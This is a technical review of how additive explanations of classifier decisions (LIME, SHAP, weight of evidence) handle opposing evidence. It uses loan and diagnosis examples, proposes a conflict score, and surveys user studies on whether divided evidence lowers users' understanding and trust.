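# How users understand and trust explanations of classifier decisions with opposing evidence

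## What does an explanation of a classifier's decision contain?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify an email as spam or not spam, or a loan application as one to approve or refuse. Hospitals and lenders use classifiers to advise the staff who make the final decision. Most modern classifiers are too complicated for anyone to tell directly why an input was assigned to a particular class, so over the past decade researchers have developed methods that explain single decisions after the fact. The user usually gets a short list of factors, each with a weight for or against the outcome.

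In some of these lists, one factor carries nearly all the weight. In others, large factors favor opposite decisions and partly cancel, so the outcome depends on what remains. Only user studies can settle whether people find a decision with opposing factors harder to follow and trust its explanation less, though both seem plausible.

### Score, probability and threshold

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to assess loan applications. The classifier has learned from past loans, some repaid and some not. It uses a new applicant's credit history, income, loan size and time in the current job to compute a single number, the score. In many classifiers, the score is the log-odds of repayment, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of repayment to the chance of default. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of repayment, a score of 3 means about 95%, and a score of −3 means about 5%. The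 score and the probability carry the same information, but explanation methods often use the score because effects add up more simply on that scale.

To turn a score into a decision, the bank needs a decision threshold, the score at which the classifier switches from one class to the other. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores two emails at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

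The default decision threshold is usually a probability of 0.5, or a score of 0, but a lender has good reason to change it. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses German credit data and assumes that lending to a bad risk costs five times as much as turning away a good customer. The bank should then approve a loan only when the odds of repayment are better than five to one, which means a probability above about 83% or a score above about 1.6. The tutorial used an automatic search to find the threshold with the lowest cost, which reduced the total cost of errors on the test applicants from 209 units to 143 with the same underlying model.

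So the bank refuses an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying, partly because of its own costs rather than anything in the application. The threshold also determines which decisions are ambiguous, because an ambiguous decision is one whose score lies near it. At this bank, approving an applicant with an 84% chance of repaying is an ambiguous decision, while refusing one with a 50% chance is fairly clear.

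### A baseline and a list of contributions

An additive explanation splits the score into a baseline and one signed number for each factor. The baseline is the score the model would give if it had no information about this applicant, in practice usually an average over past applicants. Each signed number is that factor's contribution, the amount by which it moves the score:

score = baseline + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + … + contribution M

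Contributions that favour the predicted class are evidence, and those that go against it are counter-evidence. The labels depend on the outcome. A low income lowers the score, so it is counter-evidence if the bank approves the loan and evidence if it refuses.

Most of the user studies obtain the contributions with one of two methods. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the older one, LIME. LIME makes many copies of the input with pieces removed (words from a text, patches from an image) and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are more like the original and limiting the number of terms. The formula's coefficients are the contributions. The formula approximates the classifier only near this input and may be quite wrong elsewhere.

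Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated the idea with a flu diagnosis in which sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The idea therefore included opposing factors from the start, but users do not always see them. For image classifiers, the same paper shows only the patches that favour the class in question.

The second method is SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share the additive form above, and proposed SHAP as a way to calculate its numbers. SHAP starts from the baseline, reveals the factors one at a time, and records how far the model's expected output moves at each step. Because the size of a step can depend on which factors have already been revealed, SHAP averages each factor's step over every possible order.

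A worked example in lecture slides from LMU Munich uses a model that predicts bicycle hire from humidity, temperature and wind speed. The output is a count rather than a class, but the arithmetic is the same. The average prediction is 4515, and the prediction for the day in question is 2573. Humidity raises the prediction by 120 if it is added first, lowers it by 27 if added after temperature alone, raises it by 91 if added after wind speed alone, and lowers it by 50 if added last. It comes first in two of the six possible orders and last in two, so its average contribution across all six is +34. Temperature contributes −1654 and wind speed −322, and adding the three contributions to the average prediction gives the prediction for that day (4515 + 34 − 1654 − 322 = 2573).

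*Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, mentions two alternatives to averaging for dealing with the order. One is to put the most important factors first, and the other is to list interactions between factors as separate items. Lundberg and Lee proved that, within the additive form, averaging is the only rule that meets three conditions: the contributions must add up exactly to the output; an absent factor must get zero; and if the model changes so that a factor matters more, its contribution must not shrink. LIME with its standard settings can break the first or third condition, so the contributions it lists may not add up to the output.

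Humidity's modest +34 is an average of positive and negative effects, some of them several times larger, so even with the proof, the sign of a contribution is not a plain fact about the input. A factor that looks nearly irrelevant in the list may matter a good deal, in ways that depend on the other factors.

### One strong factor, or factors on both sides

Suppose the bank's baseline is 0.8 and its threshold 1.6. Here are three invented applicants, all of whom the classifier approves.

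| | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Credit history | +2.0 | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| Income | +0.2 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| Size of loan | +0.1 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| Time in job | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Score | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Chance of repayment | 95% | 95% | 85% |

Applicant A has a dominant-factor explanation, in which one contribution is far larger than all the others. Put into words, the explanation is that the model approved the loan because the applicant has always repaid earlier ones. Applicant B has an opposed-evidence explanation, with sizeable contributions on both sides. The model approved this loan because of a clean credit history and a high income, although the loan is large and the applicant started the job only recently. The decision, score and probability are the same for both applicants, but a reader of B's explanation also has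 to work out why the reasons for approval outweighed the reasons against it.

Studies often show explanations as bars instead of sentences. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan requests each, with different kinds of help. One group saw the model's prediction and confidence, along with a bar for each attribute of the applicant. The bar was green if the attribute favoured acceptance and purple if it favoured rejection, and it was longer if the attribute contributed more. An applicant like A would have one long green bar, and an applicant like B would have a mixture of long bars in both colours.

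Applicants B and C show that opposing evidence is different from ambiguity. C's decision is ambiguous because 1.7 barely clears the threshold, yet no factor opposes it. B's factors conflict, but the decision is not at all close. Opposing evidence is also separate from the length of an explanation. All three explanations list four factors, and a list of twenty could still point entirely one way.

As *Signed Evidence Flow* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) explains, ordinary contributions account for the difference between the score and the baseline, but the decision depends on the difference between the score and the threshold. Accounting for the decision therefore requires a further term, the baseline minus the threshold, which here is −0.8. C's +0.9 of evidence is then set against −0.8, although nothing in the application counts against approval. Any conflict score (a number that is low when nearly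 all contributions point one way and high when they largely cancel) will depend on whether its designer included this term.

### What user studies measure

"Understanding" and "trust" each cover at least two things that researchers measure differently.

Perceived understanding is how well users say they understand a decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using experiments in which a simulated AI judged the fat content of meals from photographs. After each recommendation, participants rated their agreement with "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" from 1 to 5. A widely used questionnaire from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) has a similar item about how the tool as a whole works, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still uses it with small changes of wording. The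 difference between rating one decision and rating the whole tool matters for the comparison between A and B, because users can feel they understand the bank's model in general but not one of its decisions, and a single rating at the end of a session would miss that.

Comprehension is how well users answer test questions about the decision or predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two prediction tests. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and the explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input. For the loan, they might be asked whether the model would still approve applicant B for half the amount. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the forward-simulation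 test inputs because a LIME explanation shows the predicted probability, which reveals the answer. Studies that don't separate them may only measure whether people can read the prediction from the explanation.

Stated trust is the trust users report on a questionnaire. In the meal experiments, the item was "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably in general. The trust scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* measures the general kind. Answering it requires considerable experience with the tool, so it is poorly suited to comparing two loan decisions a minute apart.

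Reliance is whether users follow the classifier's advice. The sample question is the task itself: "Do you accept or reject this application?" Cau and Spano counted how often the answer matched the model's prediction. That count includes people who would have given the same answer without advice, so *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) adds the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the model's prediction. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right, so researchers also study appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure it.

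These measures can give different results for several reasons. A tidy explanation can make readers feel they have understood without enabling them to predict anything; Hase and Bansal found no sign that people's ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them. Attention to the explanation also varies by task. People have to study it to answer a question such as "What will the AI decide?", but someone deciding whether to approve a loan can skip it, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many do so to save effort. Reliance also has causes other than trust. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, or may trust one highly because it tends to agree with them.

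Users' ratings of their own understanding and trust seem to be more closely related to each other than either is to behaviour. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), perceived understanding and perceived trust rose together when users got explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between trust ratings and following the advice was only .425, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unaccounted for. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measures trust through reliance instead of questionnaires, citing the unreliability of questionnaires and the way people misread the items.

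### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that users understand an opposed-evidence decision less well than a dominant-factor decision, and trust its explanation less. Because there are four measures, this is several hypotheses, and some could be true while others are false. Users might find B's explanation harder than A's but make better predictions with it, because it shows what would have to change for the bank to refuse. It might lower their trust in that decision but raise their trust in the model, because it includes the evidence against the model's advice. Or users might look only at the longest bar and respond to A and B in the same way.

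A clean test would compare cases like A and B, with the same score and the same number of factors, so that only the opposition between factors differs. Much of the evidence that looks relevant does not come from such a comparison. For example, *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports that people comprehend SHAP explanations significantly less well for cases close to the decision boundary. This would support the hypothesis only if opposing factors caused the difficulty, rather than the score's closeness to the boundary.

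## How can we measure whether the evidence is one-sided or divided?

The difference between applicants A and B was easy to see in a table of four factors. A study that sorts hundreds of cases needs a numerical measure, and Opoku and Banahene propose one that works on any list of signed contributions.

They start from two totals. Total support is the sum of the contributions that favour a class, and total opposition is the sum of those that go against it, with the minus signs dropped. Two further quantities follow:

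net evidence = support − opposition

evidence mass = support + opposition

The net evidence determines which class wins. The mass is the amount of evidence of either sign, including everything that cancels out on the way to the result. The direction index and the conflict score are both fractions of the mass:

direction index = (support − opposition) / (support + opposition + ε)

conflict score = 2 × min(support, opposition) / (support + opposition + ε)

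The tiny constant ε, 10⁻¹² in Opoku and Banahene's experiments, prevents division by zero when there is no evidence. They count support for one fixed class, such as approval, so the direction index is near 1 when almost all the evidence favours approval, near −1 when almost all favours refusal, and near 0 when the sides balance. The conflict score is near 0 when nearly all the evidence favours one side, whichever side that is, and near 1 when the sides balance.

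Without ε, the conflict score equals 1 − |net evidence| / mass, or one minus the absolute value of the direction index. It is probably easiest to read as twice the weaker side's share of the mass. If a tenth of the mass goes against the decision, the conflict score is 0.2.

### Ambiguity and opposition

The four cases below are invented and unrelated to the bank's applicants. Contributions are in log-odds, and the baseline and threshold are both 0, so the net evidence equals the score.

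| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +1.2, +0.1, −0.1 | +2.4, +0.9, −1.6, −0.5 | +0.06, +0.04 | +2.0, −1.9 |
| Support | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Opposition | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Net evidence | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evidence mass | 1.4 | 5.4 | 0.10 | 3.9 |
| Direction index | 0.86 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Conflict score | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.97 |
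| Probability | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

A user who sees only "77%" cannot tell case A from case B, although one rests on a single strong factor and the other on large factors that oppose each other. Cases C and D are both ambiguous, C because there is hardly any evidence and D because there is plenty but it nearly cancels out. So a decision can be ambiguous without opposing evidence, and it can be fairly confident even when the evidence is opposed.

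Opoku and Banahene prove that, for any nonzero net evidence, the mass can be any number at least as large, and the conflict score varies with it. In a model like this one, the probability fixes the net evidence, so the probability determines the conflict score only if all cases with the same probability also have the same mass. They add that this does not show that conflict predicts errors.

Ambiguity and opposition are still related. When a decision is close, the net evidence is near zero, so support and opposition must be nearly equal, and opposition can be low only if there is little evidence in total. That is probably uncommon in a model with dozens of active factors, so a researcher who picks cases near the threshold will mostly pick high-conflict cases without meaning to. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, the cases near the boundary may also have been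 the ones with the most conflict.

Researchers who study uncertainty in neural networks make a similar distinction. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) uses the term vacuity for uncertainty from too little evidence, and dissonance for uncertainty from conflicting evidence. In its example with two classes, evidence amounts of 1 and 99 give a clear decision, 50 and 50 give high dissonance, and 1 and 1 give high vacuity, which is common for inputs unlike the training data. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* formally derives vacuity and dissonance as two separate sources of a prediction's entropy (a standard measure of its overall uncertainty). The amounts in the example are totals for each class, not contributions of single factors, but case C resembles 1 and 1, and case D resembles 50 and 50.

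The conflict score is a ratio, so it has to be read together with the mass. Contributions of +0.06 and −0.05 have a conflict score of 0.91, but both are too small to matter. An opposed-evidence explanation has sizeable contributions on both sides, so a researcher looking for one has to set a minimum mass as well as a minimum conflict score. Any rule that turns contributions into verbal labels needs a similar cut-off.

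A case with a low conflict score can also lack a dominant factor. For example, twelve contributions of +0.1 have a conflict score of 0. Attribution entropy is better suited to detecting dominance because it measures how evenly the contributions are spread in size, regardless of sign. Opoku and Banahene ranked the same cases by both measures and found a rank correlation of 0.12 on a diabetes dataset, 0.08 on a heart-disease dataset and 0.81 on a mammography dataset. In some data, then, the cases with divided evidence are largely the cases with many comparable factors. A user study on such data could easily confuse the effects of divided evidence with those of having many factors.

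A high conflict score means that a decision is sensitive to errors that grow with the contributions, but not necessarily to errors of a given absolute size. Opoku and Banahene write that "High conflict means low evidence margin". Their margin is the amount of evidence that would have to move from the winning side to the losing side to produce a tie, which is half the net evidence. Their claim is true only for cases with equal mass, since the margin is 0.6 for both A and B even though B has the higher conflict score. A better argument for calling B fragile is that each contribution may be wrong by some percentage of its own size. In the worst case, where every error hurts the winning side, errors of 22% would bring B to a tie, while A could withstand errors of up to 86%. D would tie with errors of less than 3%. The percentage needed for a tie is always one minus the conflict score.

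### Centring on the threshold

In the four cases, the baseline and the threshold were equal, but the bank's baseline was 0.8 and its threshold was 1.6. Suppose an applicant has just two contributions, +0.3 and +0.2. They raise the score to 1.3, which is below the threshold, so the bank refuses the loan. Yet the direction index calculated from the contributions alone is 1 and the conflict score is 0, which looks like unanimous evidence for approval.

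The list leaves out a term, the bank's baseline minus its threshold, which is −0.8. Including it changes the net evidence to −0.3, so its sign agrees with the refusal, and changes the conflict score to 0.77. Opoku and Banahene call evidence "decision-aligned" when it adds up to the score minus the threshold, and all their results about confidence and overturned decisions depend on the evidence being decision-aligned.

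The extra term can change the conflict score a great deal, as it does for the bank's three applicants:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict score, factors only | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Conflict score, centred on the threshold | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Applicant C now has the highest conflict score of the three, although all the opposition comes from the bank's policy and the average applicant.

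The centred score is the right one for relating conflict to the decision. The factors-only score seems more suitable for studying how people react to opposing factors, at least if the display leaves out the extra term, because users cannot be confused by opposition they never see. If a study reports only "the conflict score", readers cannot tell which of the two was used.

### Weight of evidence

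So far, a contribution has meant the number an explainer such as LIME or SHAP returns. Weight of evidence, an older idea, gives that number a meaning in terms of probability. It goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good later popularised it. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to explaining classifiers.

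Let h be a hypothesis, such as "the patient has the flu", and e a piece of evidence, such as a fever. Bayes' rule gives the probability of h once e is known:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The same rule holds for "not h". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(e), and taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

log [P(h | e) / P(not h | e)] = log [P(h) / P(not h)] + log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

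The left side is the log-odds of flu after learning of the fever, and the first term on the right is the log-odds before. The last term is the weight of evidence, which is positive if the fever is more likely with flu than without it and negative if less likely. In the example Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use, a fever is twice as likely in patients with flu as in those without it, so its weight is log 2, or about +0.69, and it doubles the odds of flu.

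The weight does not depend on how common the flu is. Suppose 1 patient in 20 has it, so the log-odds start at −2.94. The fever raises them to −2.25, a probability of just under 10%. Although all the evidence favours flu, a classifier with a threshold of 0 still predicts "no flu". The starting log-odds have the same role as the extra term in the bank example.

Weights add up even when the pieces of evidence are related. If the patient also has chills, the chain rule of probability splits the joint likelihood into the likelihood of a fever and the likelihood of chills *given* a fever:

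total weight = log [P(fever | flu) / P(fever | no flu)] + log [P(chills | fever, flu) / P(chills | fever, no flu)]

Each further symptom adds a term of this kind, conditional on all the earlier ones. A naive Bayes classifier treats the factors as independent within each class, so conditioning on earlier factors makes no difference and each factor has a single fixed weight. Logistic regression has no unique weight for each factor. The simplest choice is to multiply the factor's value by its coefficient, which assumes that the coefficients do not reflect interactions.

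A weight of evidence always compares two hypotheses, so with more than two classes its sign can depend on the alternative. A symptom may favour flu over a cold but pneumonia over flu. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues deal with this by ruling out classes in steps. In their example, they first explain why the model favoured viral diseases over bacterial ones, and then why it favoured flu over the other viral diseases. Opoku and Banahene compare the predicted class with each alternative separately and report the highest conflict score.

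Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also tested their explanations with ten machine-learning practitioners, chosen at random from 41 respondents to a recruitment survey. On average, they rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 7. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they used the tool to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features. The tool displayed a coloured bar for each feature or group of features, along with the prior odds and the total weight. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers scored their answers against a prepared key.

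Seven of the ten participants had trouble with prior class probabilities. That part took up a third of their tutorial time on average, and most participants still ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They nevertheless managed to answer the questions for which priors mattered, perhaps because the class probabilities were also on the screen. Participants generally understood the weights, but some mistook a negative weight for a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. Using the step-by-step version, seven of the ten accurately explained why the model had ruled out particular classes.

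Ten interviews without a comparison group cannot show how common these mistakes are, and the study did not compare one-sided cases with divided ones. Still, both mistakes involve parts of an explanation that matter when the evidence is divided. Misreading minus signs should mislead people more in a case like B than in a case like A, because B's counter-evidence is large. The trouble with priors also suggests that showing baseline minus threshold as another bar would not be enough to make people use it. The participants were practitioners who had a tutorial, so loan officers or patients would presumably have more trouble with both minus signs and priors.

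### Where the measures break down

The conflict score takes the contributions as given. If the list could reasonably have been different, so could the score.

Naive Bayes can overcount correlated factors. Suppose a hospital records two thermometer readings that always agree, and a high reading doubles the odds of flu. By the chain rule, the reading considered first has a weight of +0.69 (the natural log of 2) and the other has a weight of 0, because it adds nothing new. Naive Bayes gives both a weight of +0.69, which quadruples the odds. Any counter-evidence then looks weaker than it is.

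Correlation between factors can also create conflict. Suppose the two factors in case D are an applicant's monthly income and yearly income. Because they carry the same information, a linear model can fit the data about equally well with a large positive coefficient on one and a large negative coefficient on the other. The explanation would list +2.0 and −1.9, with a conflict score of 0.97, even though the combined effect of income is small and positive. Explainers that replace one factor at a time have a further problem, because they have to run the model on inputs where monthly and yearly income do not match.

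Opoku and Banahene recommend treating strongly related factors as one group, which would turn case D into a single contribution of +0.1 with no conflict. That is sensible for the two incomes. But when a group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions, grouping can only lower the conflict score or leave it unchanged, because the net evidence stays the same and the mass cannot increase.

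Case B shows how large the effect can be. Merging the first factor with the third and the second with the fourth gives contributions of +0.8 and +0.4, and lowers the conflict score from 0.78 to 0. Grouping the two positive factors together and the two negative factors together leaves the score at 0.78, although the decision is the same. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues offered ten participants explanations by feature and by group, and found no overwhelming preference; all ten switched between them. A participant who switched views in case B might see divided evidence in one and one-sided evidence in the other.

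Leaving factors out has a similar effect. For long lists, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest showing only the largest weights, and cite Good's rule of thumb of a minimum size of 2. Under that rule, the user would see only +2.4 in case B, which would look like a dominant-factor explanation.

Whether a feature counts as evidence or counter-evidence can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a linear model adds 0.05 to the score for every thousand of income, and an applicant earns 40,000. Compared with the average past applicant, who earned 35,000, income contributes +0.25. Compared with approved applicants, who earned 50,000 on average, it contributes −0.5. The simple weight of evidence for logistic regression, value times coefficient, in effect compares the applicant with someone who has no income, so the contribution is +2.0. The total score is the same in each case because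 the baseline score makes up the difference. None of these baselines is wrong, but they suit different purposes. Comparing with past applicants suits a general check of the model, while comparing with approved applicants may be more useful to someone who wants to know why the bank refused. Centring on the threshold corrects the total but does not change the signs of the individual contributions.

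Two methods can also disagree about the sign of a factor's contribution when the baseline is the same. In the LMU bicycle-hire example, SHAP's averaging gave humidity a contribution of +34. Opoku and Banahene's general-purpose method measures how the output would change if one factor took typical values while all the others stayed as they are. That is the same as adding humidity last, which gave −50. Humidity was a minor factor that day, so the conflict score would hardly change, but a disagreement over a factor as large as the −1.6 in case B would change the explanation completely.

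Adjusting contributions to match a required total can change their signs. Contributions obtained by replacing one factor at a time do not always add up to that total, and Opoku and Banahene suggest dividing any shortfall equally among the factors. Suppose the raw values are +0.9, +0.2 and −0.1, and they should add up to 1.6. Adding 0.2 to each gives +1.1, +0.4 and +0.1, so the only factor that counted against the decision now appears to support it.

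Opoku and Banahene acknowledge that results vary with the attribution method and ask users of their score to report which one they chose. They also measure sign stability, the share of repeated calculations in which a factor keeps its sign when the data or the model changes slightly. In their tests, refitting the model 40 times took 30 to 39 times as long as fitting and scoring it once. With that many refits, one of their error bounds guarantees only that the estimate of a factor's sign stability is within about 0.21 of the true value, with 95% probability. Sign stability also does not measure disagreement between explainers, because every refit uses the same attribution method. For a user study, a precaution that needs less computation is to run two explainers on each candidate case and keep only those where the large contributions have the same signs under both.

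## Do users understand and trust explanations less when the evidence is divided?

No published study seems to directly compare explanations in which one factor dominates with explanations in which the evidence is divided, for otherwise similar decisions. Indirect findings give little sign that divided evidence lowers users' stated trust, and only weak grounds for thinking that it lowers their comprehension.

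The hypothesis is still reasonable. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) trace much of the inconsistency in people's ordinary choices to pronounced tradeoffs between the options. But reading an explanation is easier than making a choice, because the classifier has already weighed the two sides.

### One-sided and two-sided explanations of the same verdict

The closest evidence to a direct comparison comes from part of a fact-checking experiment with a different aim. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess eight claims each with the help of a language model. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict (true or false) and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

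Each of the three groups got a different explanation. One group of 69 participants got only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. Another 69 got a verdict explanation, which gave the main reasons for the verdict in two or three numbered points. The remaining 70 got an uncertainty explanation, which described where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted and how this raised or lowered the model's certainty.

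One of the claims was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model classified this as false with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation gave three reasons, all against the claim. One was that within three years, a well-placed windmill can generate as much energy as it took to build. The uncertainty explanation listed one contradiction between the claim and a document, which raised the model's certainty, and two points of agreement, which lowered it.

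For a claim like this, then, one group read only evidence for the verdict, while another read evidence and counter-evidence. The researchers also edited the explanations of each claim to similar lengths, so length is unlikely to account for any difference between the groups. These were the averages:

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (10–50) | 33.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
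| Verdicts used | 51.8% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Usefulness of explanations (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |
| Helpfulness of explanations (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |

Two-sided explanations did slightly worse than one-sided ones on most measures, but none of the differences is statistically significant. (For trust, the paper reports an F statistic of .091 with a p-value of .40. These are inconsistent, but an F of 0.91 would give that p-value, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) People who read two-sided explanations were also no more inclined to check the documents; 55% opened all of them, compared with 57% of those who read one-sided explanations.

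This is a null result for stated trust, though not a very strong one. With its sample size, the experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but it could easily have missed a small one. Participants rated their trust once, after all eight claims, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they distrusted particular explanations. Warren and colleagues did not test comprehension.

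The counter-evidence could also be weak. In the windmill example, one of the two points of agreement was that "expended to" in the document matched "invested in building" in the claim. If people find such an explanation confusing, it may be because the points are odd rather than because they conflict. One participant in this group found the AI "very contradictory and confused" on some claims. Others used the stated sources of uncertainty to decide when to trust the system less, as the researchers presumably hoped.

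The model's certainty had a clearer effect than the type of explanation. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50%, and 46.5% of those below. Their average confidence in their own decisions, which is not a measure of trust in the AI, fell from about 5.9 to 5.6 out of 7. Neither change can be attributed to conflicting evidence, because participants saw the certainty percentage in every condition. Use of the verdicts fell most in the group with no explanation, from 64.5% to 43.8%, but the size of the fall did not differ significantly between groups.

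The correlation of .425 between trust ratings and following the advice, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints, also comes from this experiment. The paper also reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups, between −.17 and −.35. The groups had nearly the same average trust and use of the verdicts, so these figures can't all be right. One of them probably has the wrong sign, and the .425 needs some caution until the researchers clear this up.

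### Cases near the threshold

The strongest evidence that comprehension drops comes from *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, by Jalali and colleagues. They analysed the answers of 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. Of these, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations of a neural network that used five features to classify Boston homes as low, medium or high price. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the charts.

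Each participant first studied explanations of three low-price homes, then answered the same four multiple-choice questions about each of two more homes. The model put both in the low-price class, but it was confident about the first, while the second was nearer the threshold. The questions asked which two features most influenced a low-price prediction and how the values of particular features affected it. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I do not know" scored 0.

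With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.18 for the clear case to 5.55 for the borderline case, a significant drop. With LIME, it rose from 5.42 to 6.00, but the change was not significant. The average of 8.18 does not fit the scoring rule as described, because four questions at 2 points each allow a maximum of 8. Perhaps the question about two features earned points for each.

There are several reasons to doubt that divided evidence caused the drop. The most important is that participants answered using explanations of the other three homes, without seeing one for the home in question. The researchers had chosen those three so that several features contributed to the low-price prediction, and what people learned from them may have carried over less well to a borderline home. That would be a useful finding about how explanations generalise, but it would be little evidence of whether people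 can follow a divided explanation when they are shown one.

The study also used only one home of each kind, so any other difference between the two could have caused the drop. The paper does not give the contributions for either home, so readers cannot calculate a conflict score. The clear case always came first, so practice should have helped with the borderline case, while fatigue would have hurt. The LIME group saw the cases in the same order and its score did not drop, which counts against fatigue. But its score on the clear case was already low, partly because of "I do not know" answers about F3, so it had less room to fall.

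The order of the cases probably explains which one participants found harder. Of the 20 participants asked, 15 found the clear case harder. One of them had not yet known how to use the charts when they saw it, and found the borderline case easy to understand by comparison. Yet none of the 15 answered the questions about the borderline case correctly. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) reports a similar mismatch. People made more errors in harder scenarios but gave similar ratings for understandability. If divided evidence reduces comprehension, a study that only asks people how well they understood might therefore not detect it.

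Comprehension seems to have improved when Jalali and colleagues gave people more explanations of borderline cases in a later part of their study. Participants first saw one explained home from each price class and predicted the model's output for two new homes, both of which the model misclassified. They then answered the same questions again with explanations of misclassified and counterfactual examples, all close to the threshold. The number who answered correctly rose from 4 to 15 in the LIME group and from 7 to 12 in the SHAP group. The average score rose significantly in both groups after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Without the adjustment, the SHAP result was not quite significant (p = .055).

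Practice may account for some of the gain, because everyone repeated the same questions and there was no group without the extra examples. But the result still counts against the idea that people can't learn anything from explanations near the threshold. Comprehension also differed from perceived understanding again. Eight people in the SHAP group scored higher in the later part but still described the charts as very confusing. One complained of "too many bars and numbers".

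Counterfactual examples can mislead people in other ways. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), seven participants assumed that the features in the smallest change that would alter a prediction were also the most important to the original prediction. Another saw that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that their values must be low and should be increased, though a negative contribution implies neither. Like the misread minus signs in the weight-of-evidence interviews, such mistakes should matter more when the evidence is divided.

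Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, studied reliance rather than comprehension. Participants guessed from eight attributes whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, saw the model's prediction, and chose between it and their own guess. The 40 cases were divided equally among five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%. Nine participants also saw a SHAP chart, with orange bars for attributes that favoured a high income and blue bars for those that favoured a low one.

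The chart included a bar for the base chance, and the prediction depended on which colour had the greater total length, so the two colours nearly balanced when the model's confidence was near 50%. When the nine people who saw the chart disagreed with the model, they switched to its prediction about equally often at every level of confidence, much like the people who saw no explanation. If seeing divided evidence had made them rely less on the model's advice, they would have switched less often near 50%. A third group, which saw the model's confidence as a number, switched more often when that number was high.

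Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the result suggests that people may not notice the balance of the bars, or may not treat it as a reason for doubt. Zhang and colleagues also found that people had more trouble judging cases on their own when the model had low confidence in them. So in any study of borderline cases, users may feel less sure or make more mistakes because the applicant or claim is hard to judge, whatever the explanation looks like.

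### Are simpler explanations better?

A dominant-factor explanation is simple, so the hypothesis would gain some support if people generally preferred simple explanations. The evidence on this is mixed.

*Explainable agency* (2024) compared 18 pairs of explanations, each with a more abstract and a more complex version. In 10 of the pairs, participants rated the complex version significantly higher on all five questions. The ratings seemed to depend largely on whether participants learned anything new from the extra material. Rules that explained why certain conditions cause fog helped them connect the pieces of information, but they considered the additions to a heatwave prediction common sense. Many also complained that the complex versions were repetitive.

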